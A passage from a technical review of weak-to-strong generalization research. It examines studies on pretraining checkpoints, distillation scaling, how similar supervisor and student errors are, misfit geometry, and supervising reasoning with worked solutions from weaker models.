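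The amount of training also matters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) varied it from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and found that a student larger than its teacher beats the teacher only when data are limited. With enough data, the student's loss rises again until it matches the teacher's. Fine-tuning on a few thousand weak labels uses far less data than that, but the finding means that a large student's advantage in one of these grids could shrink if it trained on many more labels from the same supervisor.

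## Students tested throughout pretraining

Stronger students have usually been larger models so far, but a student of fixed size also gets stronger as its pretraining goes on, which widens the gap. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed two students using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. The students started out worse than their supervisors, overtook them and then stopped improving.

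### 471 checkpoints under two small supervisors

The students were EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, with 154 checkpoints, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B, with 317. Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B supplied the weak labels. The task was to predict which of two answers was preferred, on one dataset about helpfulness (HH-RLHF) and one about harmlessness (CAI-Harmless). From each dataset, Yao and colleagues took 4,000 comparisons with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing.

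Each student was a frozen checkpoint with a trainable linear head, a single layer that turns the model's internal features into a score. Training used each weak label once, in batches of 16, for a total of 250 updates. Because the features stayed fixed during this training, differences between checkpoints must come from the features learned in pretraining.

On both datasets, both students' accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, improved progressively, and then levelled off and fluctuated. Pythia-6.9B was no more accurate than its supervisor over roughly the first 15 checkpoints.

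### Phase transition or gradual rise?

Yao and colleagues call the change from failure to success a phase transition. In their theory, a student can overtake its supervisor once pretraining brings it within a threshold distance of the right answer, but not before. A real threshold would make it risky to extrapolate from weaker students to stronger ones.

The measured curves are weak evidence for a threshold. A phase transition is abrupt, but the paper describes the rise as progressive. A student that starts out worse than a fixed supervisor and ends up better must overtake it at some point, even if it improves gradually, so overtaking doesn't show an abrupt change. Checking whether the rise gets steeper in larger students would be a better test, but the study has only one student size per family.

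The timing of the Pythia checkpoints also exaggerates the early failure. EleutherAI saved one checkpoint before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The first 15 checkpoints therefore make up about a tenth of the total but end at step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through pretraining.

At that point the "strong" student was not yet strong. All Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so the finished Pythia-6.9B has used about seven times as much compute as the finished Pythia-1B. If the supervisor was the finished model, the student had used only about a fifth of its supervisor's compute at step 4,000 and didn't match it until around step 21,000. It is not surprising that such a student does worse than its supervisor.

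The strong ceiling would show whether the early checkpoints could have beaten the supervisor even when trained on correct labels. If they couldn't, there was no performance gap to recover. Yao and colleagues trained ceiling models, but their plots show only the student's and supervisor's accuracy, so readers can't work out how PGR changed during pretraining.

The levelling off is weak evidence about wide gaps, because the compute gap in the Pythia experiment is at most about sevenfold, compared with about 256-fold in EleutherAI's replication. The task may also matter, because Yao and colleagues tested only preferences, and recovery on chat preferences in the GPT-4 family was low at almost any gap.

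### Linear probes as a predictor

Yao and colleagues then looked for a property of a checkpoint that predicts how well it will learn from weak labels. They considered linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary in the model's feature space can separate the two classes. To measure it, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's last-layer features using correct labels.

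The table compares how well the probe's accuracy and the model's pretraining loss predict the student's accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that a straight line accounts for. Spearman's correlation compares only the rank order of the checkpoints, and the table omits its sign because a lower loss is better.

| Student and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Spearman, probe | Spearman, loss |
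|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The probe is clearly the better predictor by R² in three cases and ties with the loss in the fourth. But loss falls steeply early in pretraining and slowly later, so a straight line can fit badly even if a lower loss reliably goes with a better student. Rank correlation avoids this problem. By that measure, the probe's lead is much smaller, and the loss is the better predictor on OLMo and harmlessness.

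Some of the correlation is also nearly automatic. The student in this experiment is itself a linear classifier on frozen features, and it differs from the probe mainly in being trained on the supervisor's labels. The probe's accuracy is therefore roughly a strong ceiling, and a student with a higher ceiling would be expected to do better. Fine-tuning the whole student, as Burns and colleagues did on language tasks, would be a harder test of the probe.

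The correlation plots cover only the first 50 checkpoints, a little over a quarter of pretraining for Pythia. Both accuracies rise sharply early on, and two rising curves will correlate even if neither affects the other. A more useful test would be whether the probe distinguishes good late checkpoints from bad ones. The probe also needs correct labels, which limits its use on tasks that people can't label.

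### The fluctuation at late checkpoints

Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuation to noise in the weak labels. But the accuracy of the linear probes, which were trained on correct labels, also fluctuates at late checkpoints, so the features themselves are probably changing from one checkpoint to the next.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings of this kind in OLMo3, a later family from the same institute. In one test, the model saw solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and its scores on common benchmarks stayed smooth throughout.

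The swings also affected what models learned from fine-tuning. After the same mathematics training, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The contrast isn't typical, because the researchers chose these two checkpoints for their large differences on the other tests. They didn't study weak supervision, but if weak-to-strong training is similarly sensitive, a small difference between two students could depend on when their developers stopped pretraining.

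### What the theory proves

The theory in Yao and colleagues' paper replaces the language model with something much simpler. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct output depends only on where the input lies along one direction, v*:

correct output = f(v* · x)

The function f is known, so learning the task means finding the direction v*. The supervisor uses a wrong direction that is still somewhat aligned with v*. The student has its own direction, w, and training on the supervisor's labels gradually turns it.

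In this model, pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary the most, which helps if that direction is close to v*. Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to v* in a space with thousands of dimensions. For the difficult functions that the theory covers, such a student learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if all the labels are correct. Its best achievable performance is then below its supervisor's, as may also have been true of the earliest Pythia checkpoints.

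If the student instead starts within a certain region around v*, its expected squared distance from v* satisfies, for large d,

squared distance ≤ k · D₀ + (1 − k) · (s + 2φ²/μ²)

D₀ is the squared distance from v* to the edge of the region. The weight k starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so the starting point matters less over time. The noise from learning on one example at a time, s, plus a term for the supervisor's bias takes its place. In the bias term, φ is the limit on how far the supervisor's mistakes can shift the average update, and μ is the strength of the pull towards v*. Halving φ cuts the bias term to a quarter, but more training doesn't reduce it.

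The proof works only in a very small region. For three example functions, the region's edge is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from v*. Simulations suggest the student can succeed from much further away, perhaps about 50 degrees.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem never shows a student catching up with a supervisor that started closer to v*. If the supervisor is inside the region, the student could copy it exactly, and the average update at that point would be zero. This is possible only if φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from v*, so the bound on the student's squared distance is never lower than the supervisor's squared distance. If the supervisor is outside the region, the bound does place the student closer to v* than the supervisor, but the student was already closer before it saw any labels.

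In one of the simulations, too, the students that clearly succeed start ahead of their supervisor. The supervisor has a correlation of 0.5 with v*, or a distance of 1, while those students start at correlations of 0.7 and 0.9, or distances of about 0.77 and 0.45. In another simulation, though, a student that starts behind its supervisor overtakes it if the learning rate is right. Weak labels can therefore help such a student in this model, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

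Yao and colleagues describe pretraining as essential, but they acknowledge that other theoretical work produces weak-to-strong gains without it. They limit their claim to language models.

### Weak supervision during pretraining itself

In these experiments, weak labels come in only after pretraining. A developer could also use a small model's predictions while pretraining a larger one. The researchers behind *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* did this by mixing two losses:

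loss = (1 − α) · (error on the real next token) + α · (mismatch with the supervisor's probabilities)

The baseline for each student is the same model trained on real text alone (α = 0). This is roughly a strong ceiling, so improving on it is a stronger result than beating the supervisor. However, the student also learns from real text, not only from weak labels.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter student, with every model trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; a perplexity of 9 is equivalent to choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The numbers are percentage changes from the baseline, and positive numbers are improvements.

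| Supervisor | Perplexity, familiar kind of text | Perplexity, 11 other collections | Accuracy, 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8B | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

All three measures improve as the supervisor gets larger and the gap narrows. The benchmark gains are small. The baseline averages 43.5%, so a 1.8% relative improvement is less than one percentage point.

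Larger students also benefited less on benchmarks. With the 0.7B supervisor, accuracy changed by +1.3%, +0.7%, +0.3% and −0.3% as the student grew from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity on the other collections showed no such trend.

The study also paired a 1.7B student with supervisors of the same size that had less pretraining. The student trained on 50 billion tokens, learning partly from the supervisor. A supervisor trained on 10 billion tokens lowered the student's benchmark accuracy by 0.4%, while one trained on 30 billion raised it by 1.4%. A supervisor with less pretraining than its student can therefore help, as long as it isn't too far behind.

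The smallest of these effects may not be real. The researchers tried six values of α for each pair and reported the best one separately for each measure, which favors lucky results. For the 8B student under the two smallest supervisors, the best value was always 0.2, the lowest they tried, so a lower weight might have done less harm.

An analysis of individual tokens in 1.7B students suggests why a low weight suits a weak supervisor. On 2% to 5% of tokens, the supervisor's ten most likely predictions included the correct token but the baseline's didn't, and the students' perplexity was 30% to 40% better than the baseline's. On another 2% to 4%, only the baseline's top ten included the correct token, and the students' perplexity was 55% to 65% worse, though training on real text limits this damage.

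### With only the supervisor's labels, the student ends up close to its supervisor

Setting α to 1 removes the real next token from the loss, so the experiment is much closer to the usual weak-to-strong design. The percentages in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* imply the following perplexities for a 1.7B student under 0.7B supervisors. The baseline, which serves as the ceiling, has a perplexity of 12.2.

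| Supervisor's pretraining | Supervisor | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 21.2 | 20.5 | 0.08 |
| 30 billion tokens | 16.3 | 16.0 | 0.06 |
| 50 billion tokens | 14.9 | 14.8 | 0.03 |
| 100 billion tokens | 13.7 | 13.8 | −0.12 |

PGR is slightly higher when the gap is wider, but after 50 billion tokens of weak labels, the student's performance is always close to its supervisor's. Students that learned from a few thousand weak labels after pretraining often kept far more of their advantage over the supervisor.

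*Distillation Scaling Laws* helps explain the difference. Its researchers trained students on supervisors' predictions alone, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Larger students could beat supervisors of up to 2.72 billion parameters, but only with enough training. With far more data, the advantage disappeared again. The researchers reason that a larger student can represent whatever function the supervisor computes, and that enough labelled text pins the student to that function. As they note, this explains where the student ends up but not why it does better along the way. (Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a similar best intermediate amount of data for simple linear models.)

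The scaling law in that study has no room for this temporary advantage. In outline, it is

student's loss = supervisor's loss + a term that shrinks with student size and data

The added term is always positive, so the formula can't predict that a student will beat its supervisor, although some students in the experiments did. The formula still fits the measured losses to within about 1%, so those students presumably beat their supervisors by small margins.

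Keeping real text in the loss seems to prevent the student from merely imitating its supervisor. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a 1.7B student trained on 300 billion tokens with a weight of only 0.2 on a 0.7B supervisor's predictions. Compared with a student trained on real text alone, its perplexity was 2.4% lower on other text collections but 0.8% higher on the kind of text it was trained on.

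## Twelve model pairs: how similarity between supervisor and student predicts the gain

Pairs of models with similar capability gaps can produce very different gains, and so can a single pair on two different tasks. This may be because the gap in task performance depends only on how many questions each model gets right, not on which ones.

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and an untrained student answers 60. If both are right on 45 questions, the supervisor alone is right on another 25 and the student alone on another 15, so together they cover 85. If both are right on 58, they cover only 72. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but a student that perfectly combined its own knowledge with its supervisor's would gain 25 points in the first case and 12 in the second.

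In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether students gain more when they and their supervisors have more complementary knowledge, meaning more questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

### A similarity measure that allows for chance

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often simply by being right. If two models with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy would agree on only 50%. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

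similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer, add up the products for each question, and average over questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, chance agreement is

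chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. With more than two options, the second term is smaller, because independent models can also choose different wrong answers. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

The example works out as follows if the questions are yes-or-no and both models are always certain of their answers:

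| | Both right on 45 | Both right on 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 | 28 |
| Observed agreement | 60% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 54% |
| Similarity | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| At least one right | 85 | 72 |

A low similarity score can reflect a student's uncertainty rather than a difference in knowledge between it and its supervisor. For example, a model that gives every answer a probability of 50% has a similarity of 0 even with itself, because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 50%. Uncertainty probably doesn't explain the main result, though, since a version of the measure that counts only the models' final answers gave the same trend.

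### The results of 180 training runs

Goel and colleagues trained all 12 pairings of four supervisors and three students on 15 of the yes-or-no language tasks from the original OpenAI experiments, using the confidence loss. The supervisors were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-2, and the students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They measured similarity before the weak-to-strong training, on questions kept separate from the final test. At that point the student had only a newly trained classifier for giving yes-or-no answers. They defined the gain as the rise in the student's accuracy from this starting point, not as its lead over the supervisor. The average accuracies were:

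| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model, trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or ceiling model right | 89.2% |

These averages imply a PGR of 0.46 and a recovery over the untrained student of 66%.

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation was −0.35, and similarity accounted for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap left unexplained.

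The correlation shrinks this much because a wide accuracy gap both lowers similarity and tends to increase the gain. If a supervisor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the student on 50%, they must disagree on at least 40%, and their similarity can't exceed 0.2. The student would also be likely to gain a lot, because the supervisor's labels are much better than its own answers.

However, the supervisors started 4.1 points ahead of their students on average, whereas the research is motivated by the case of a human supervising a superhuman system, where the supervisor would start behind. Goel and colleagues also tried three weaker supervisors, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, but left them out of the analysis. On some tasks these supervisors were less accurate than the untrained student, and training on their labels made the student worse.

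The correlation of −0.85 applies to supervisors good enough to help, and including the other three might well have weakened it. A poor supervisor can differ greatly from its student simply because it is wrong more often, and low similarity would then go with a loss.

### Tasks explain more than model families do

Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. The result helps explain why some tasks produce larger gains than others, a question Burns and colleagues had left open. It is much weaker evidence about which supervisor to choose for a given task.

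It also means that the 180 runs are not independent observations. If the 12 pairs on each task count as one observation, there are only 15. A correlation of −0.85 would still be highly significant, but a partial correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2. So the evidence that similarity helps predict the gain beyond what the accuracy gap predicts is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.01 suggests.

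Model family is another possible confounder, because related models often share training data, which could make their mistakes more alike. In three of the 12 pairs, both models came from the same family. But the relationship appeared within every pair when only the task varied, and family can't explain that pattern because it is constant within a pair.

Differences between tasks are a more serious concern. On a difficult task, an untrained student may guess on many questions. Its guesses match the supervisor's answers only by chance, which lowers similarity, and its low accuracy leaves plenty of room to improve. Controlling for the gap between supervisor and student doesn't remove this effect, because two models that both score 60% have the same gap as two that both score 95%. Controlling for the distance between the untrained student's accuracy and its ceiling would be more informative.

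Goel and colleagues say they have shown correlation, not causation, and that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without harming its abilities. A simpler test would be to train one student on one task under several supervisors that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

### How much the student learned from its supervisor

The usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization is elicitation, in which the weak labels bring out what the student already knows. Complementary knowledge is another possible source of the gain, since the student might also learn things only the supervisor knew. To separate the two, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had each answered them correctly. The table shows the trained student's accuracy in each group.

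| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong | 72% | 12% |

The 72% must come from elicitation, because the supervisor got those questions wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42% to knowledge transferred from the supervisor.

The two groups differ greatly in size, however. The average accuracies imply that the ceiling model alone was right on about 10% of the questions, and the supervisor alone on about 3%. The student's correct answers in the first group therefore added roughly 7 points to its accuracy, and those in the second roughly 1 point. Elicitation seems to matter much more, at least with these models and this training method.

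Even that one point may be partly luck. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the data changes about 10% of its predictions, and they use this to explain the student's 12% accuracy on questions that both other models got wrong. The same variation would let a student correctly answer some questions that the ceiling model missed, without learning anything from the supervisor. Questions that the supervisor can answer are probably easier on average than those that both models get wrong, so retraining may change the answers to more of them. Running a second ceiling model on the same questions would show how much of the 42% comes from retraining alone.

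The same concern applies to the 89.2% that Goel and colleagues propose as a new ceiling, 2.9 points above the ordinary one. Suppose two equally accurate copies of the ceiling model disagreed on 10% of the questions. Each would be right on 5% that the other got wrong, so together they would cover 5 points more than either alone, which exceeds the 2.9 points the supervisor adds. To reach the new ceiling, the student would also have to pick the correct answer whenever the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed.

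Supervisors from the student's own family did about as well on this measure as the others. In the group where only the supervisor was right, students averaged 41% accuracy under a supervisor from their own family and 43% under one from another family. All three students did best under Phi-2, whose developer, Microsoft, made none of the students. This is weak evidence that students gain more from an unrelated supervisor, because it rests on a single supervisor.

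### Why the gain equals the misfit

Geometry also gives a reason why the kind of mistake matters, not just the number of mistakes. The same geometry underlies the earlier result in Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur's *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, when models predict numbers, a student's misfit to the weak labels guarantees a gain in squared error.

Think of a model's predictions on all possible questions as a single point. The squared distance between two points is then the average squared difference between the predictions. Let f be the correct answers, g the supervisor's predictions and s the trained student's predictions. Suppose also that the points the student can reach form a flat surface, as they do when training adjusts only a final linear layer. The derivation takes four steps:

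1. Training on the weak labels moves the student to the point on the surface closest to g. The line from g to s is therefore perpendicular to the surface.
2. If the student can represent the target, f also lies on the surface, and so does the line from s to f.
3. The two lines therefore meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖².
4. The left side is the supervisor's error and the last term is the student's error, so

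gain = ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − f‖² = ‖g − s‖²

The misfit, ‖g − s‖², is the student's remaining error on the weak labels. It is also the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent. If the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the student can't represent 7 of it, the student's squared error is 3.

Charikar and colleagues prove more generally that the gain is at least as large as the misfit whenever the set of possible students is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If the student can only approximate the target, or trains on a limited number of labels, the guaranteed gain is smaller by error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows.

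The identity doesn't guarantee a larger student any advantage, since such a student can usually represent more of the supervisor's mistakes as well as more of the target. A better pretrained student helps if its representation suits the target more than it suits the mistakes. (Exactly solvable models go further and give the gain as a function of model width and supervisor error.)

The similarity measure compares the models' answers before weak training, while misfit depends on what the student can learn from the supervisor's labels. A student that often disagrees with its supervisor at first could still learn to reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

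### The same gap with opposite results

For a student that can't fully represent the target, the error formula from Li and Cai implies

gain = part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent − error with correct labels

This explains the paper's example in which two supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5, give student errors of 3 and 6. Each supervisor's error has a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student can represent only one of them. The student's error with correct labels is 2, so its error is 3 when it can represent the part of size 1 and 6 when it can represent the part of size 4.

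| | Large part is outside the student's reach | Large part is within the student's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Part the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Gain | 2 | −1 |
| PGR | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The supervisors' error and the ceiling are the same in both columns, so the performance gap is 3 in both. But the student recovers two thirds of that gap in one column and does worse than its supervisors in the other. In this setting, the performance gap doesn't even determine whether there is a gain.

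How well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its value to the student depends on the structure of its errors. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The supervisors were artificial, and the theory covers only squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is misleading with real models.

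### Random noise in the supervisor's training

A supervisor's mistakes can also come from noise in the labels it trained on. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, work out what happens to this noise when it passes through a student. Both models in their theory are linear predictors that use a limited number of feature dimensions. Let d_w be the supervisor's number of dimensions, d_s the student's and d_shared the size of the overlap. The supervisor trains on n noisy labels with noise variance σ², and the student trains on N weak labels. The errors due to noise are then

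supervisor: σ² · d_w / n

student: σ² / (n − d_w − 1) · [d_shared + (d_s / N) · (d_w − d_shared)]

The formula for the supervisor is approximate when n is small. The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the dimensions they share, however many weak labels it is trained on. In the dimensions the student lacks, the supervisor's noise acts like random error for the student and averages out as N grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand. If the supervisor uses the car's design and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's chance errors about design are unlikely to follow any pattern in the logos.

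Suppose, as in the simulations, that the supervisor uses 200 dimensions and the student 100. With 1,000 weak labels and a large n, the student's noise error is about 15% of the supervisor's if the two models share 10 dimensions, and about 50% if they share 90. With unlimited weak labels, these figures fall only to 5% and 45%.

In the simulations, PGR was higher with less overlap, as the theory predicts. But when the label noise was small, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor, because there was little noise to remove. The pattern was similar when models estimated people's ages from real photographs. One student, based on the image model CLIP, learned from five ResNet supervisors, and PGR tended to be higher when less of the supervisor's feature space overlapped with the student's. The supervisors also differed in depth and other properties of their features, so overlap may not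 be the only cause.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also treats the similarity of the two models' representations as key to the gain. Averaging removes only random errors, though. Dong and colleagues assume that the supervisor's systematic errors are small, which is doubtful for a supervisor that cannot do the task.

### Unlabelled data can't always identify the better supervisor

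Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels, since it only compares the student's predictions with the supervisor's. If the student can represent the target, the misfit is enough to work out the gain. But the gain alone doesn't show which supervisor produces the better student, because the supervisors may start from different error levels. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus the misfit is smallest, but calculating that error requires correct labels.

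The two situations that Li and Cai construct show why unlabelled data can't always replace those labels. Each question has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other predicts −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. Nothing so far depends on the correct answers, which could be either u/2 + v or exactly the opposite. The squared errors are:

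| | Correct answer is u/2 + v | Correct answer is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 → its student | 3.25 → 4.25 | 11.25 → 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 → its student | 11.25 → 8.25 | 3.25 → 4.25 |

Supervisor 1 produces the better student in the left column and supervisor 2 in the right one, although the unlabelled data are identical.

The table also shows why the gain is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. In each column, the supervisor with the positive gain leaves its student with almost twice the error of the other student. Its labels are so inaccurate that its student still does worse, even after a large improvement on them.

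A modest number of correct labels can help find the best weighted mixture of several supervisors. Li and Cai show that the average loss from choosing imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels and grows at most with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student. This is encouraging where people can produce some reliable labels, but it doesn't help on questions nobody can answer.

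### Better models make more similar mistakes

If complementary knowledge drives part of the gain, it matters whether models become more alike as they improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of difficult questions, including in all 14 subjects of one set, MMLU-Pro. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, since similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. The trend also appeared in a version of the similarity measure that uses only final answers, but an alternative measure based on the distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend.

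The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. The base versions of Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of 0.04, while the instruction-tuned versions had 0.17. Developers may be using similar instruction data, which would make their models' answers more alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

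They also estimated the effects of family and accuracy together. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Agreement was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the smaller leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. Family therefore can't account for the whole trend.

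These comparisons are reason to worry about using one frontier model to check another of similar ability. They are less discouraging for weak-to-strong training, where the two models differ in ability by design. The estimates from Kim and colleagues imply that agreement on wrong answers is 2 to 3 points lower than average when one model is a standard deviation above average in accuracy and the other a standard deviation below. Models further apart in accuracy thus seem to make slightly less similar mistakes, although none of these models was trained on another's labels in the study.

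## Hard reasoning tasks: which supervisors help and how difficulty matters

In most of the experiments so far, the supervisor gave the student only an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, it can instead write out a full solution, which may contain mostly correct steps even if the final answer is wrong. A full solution gives the student more to learn from than an answer alone, but also more mistakes to copy.

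### Worked solutions from small reasoning models

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained students on solutions written by weaker models. The students were the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The supervisors had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each came in an ordinary version and a "reasoner" version, trained to reason step by step through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each training problem, taken from the harder levels of MATH, the supervisor wrote one solution, and the student learned to reproduce it.

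The students then took five tests: MATH-500, OlympiadBench (675 olympiad-level problems), Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics), AMC (40 school competition problems) and GPQA. The study measures success by PGR, which it calls "reasoning gap recovered", and its ceiling is the same student after reinforcement learning with correct answers. With reasoner supervisors, the scores on MATH-500 were:

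| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained on all solutions | Trained on correct ones only | Ceiling | Gap recovered (all / correct only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 7B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% | 41% / 77% |
| 1.5B → 7B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 58% / 94% |
| 1.5B → 14B | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 52% / 79% |
| 7B → 14B | 77.8% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 80.6% | 79% / 107% |
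| 14B → 32B | 80.6% | 60.4% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 188% / 200% |

The 1.5B reasoner was slightly worse than the untrained 7B student but still raised the student's score by 11 points. Yuan and colleagues emphasize a recovery of about 94%, but the 94% in the table comes from keeping only solutions with the correct final answer, which requires already knowing the answers. Without this filter, the same pair recovered 58%. The reasoners had also trained on MATH with correct answers, probably on some of the same problems, so their solutions were presumably more accurate than their test scores suggest.

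Reasoners helped at some sizes but not others. Training the 7B student on the 0.5B reasoner's unfiltered solutions lowered its score by 8 points, even though this counts as a 41% recovery by the study's measure.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure here

Making an ordinary supervisor larger, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement in the 7B student. The 32B ordinary model scored 42.5% on AMC and the 1.5B reasoner only 27.5%, yet the reasoner produced the better student:

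| Supervisor of the 7B student | Student on MATH-500 | Student on AMC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoner | 71.2% | 52.5% |
| 32B ordinary model | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The 32B model's parameter count and AMC score are equally misleading guides to its strength as a supervisor, because neither measures whether a model writes out steps that a student can reuse. By parameter count, it isn't a weak supervisor, since it is more than four times the student's size.

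One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong solution can be useful. The problem requires setting up a sum of tenth powers and then finding its last digit. The weak supervisor set up the right sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so its answer was wrong. A student that learns the method from such solutions can still do the arithmetic correctly.

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. Averaged over the five tests, the scores were:

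| Student (supervisor) | Untrained | Wrong solutions only | All solutions | Correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (1.5B reasoner) | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| 14B (7B reasoner) | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B (14B reasoner) | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on correct final answers. Some of it may not be better reasoning, however. The untrained 7B student scored 14% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Imitating any clearly laid-out solution could fix that. (Some Qwen models even improve at mathematics under random rewards.)

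### Recovery by student size

Larger students did not clearly recover more. When trained on the 1.5B reasoner's unfiltered solutions, the 14B student recovered an average of 47% over the five tests and the 32B student 50%. When trained only on correct solutions, they recovered 71% and 69%. The 7B student recovered more than either on the tests other than GPQA, but it is a mathematics model, so its size may not be the reason.

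Recovery under larger supervisors is harder to interpret because they score close to the student's ceiling. On AMC, the 7B reasoner scored 65.0%, above the 14B student's ceiling of 60.0%. The student trained on all of the reasoner's solutions scored 57.5%, worse than both, which gives a PGR of 150%. Excluding this value lowers the pair's average recovery from 53% to 28%.

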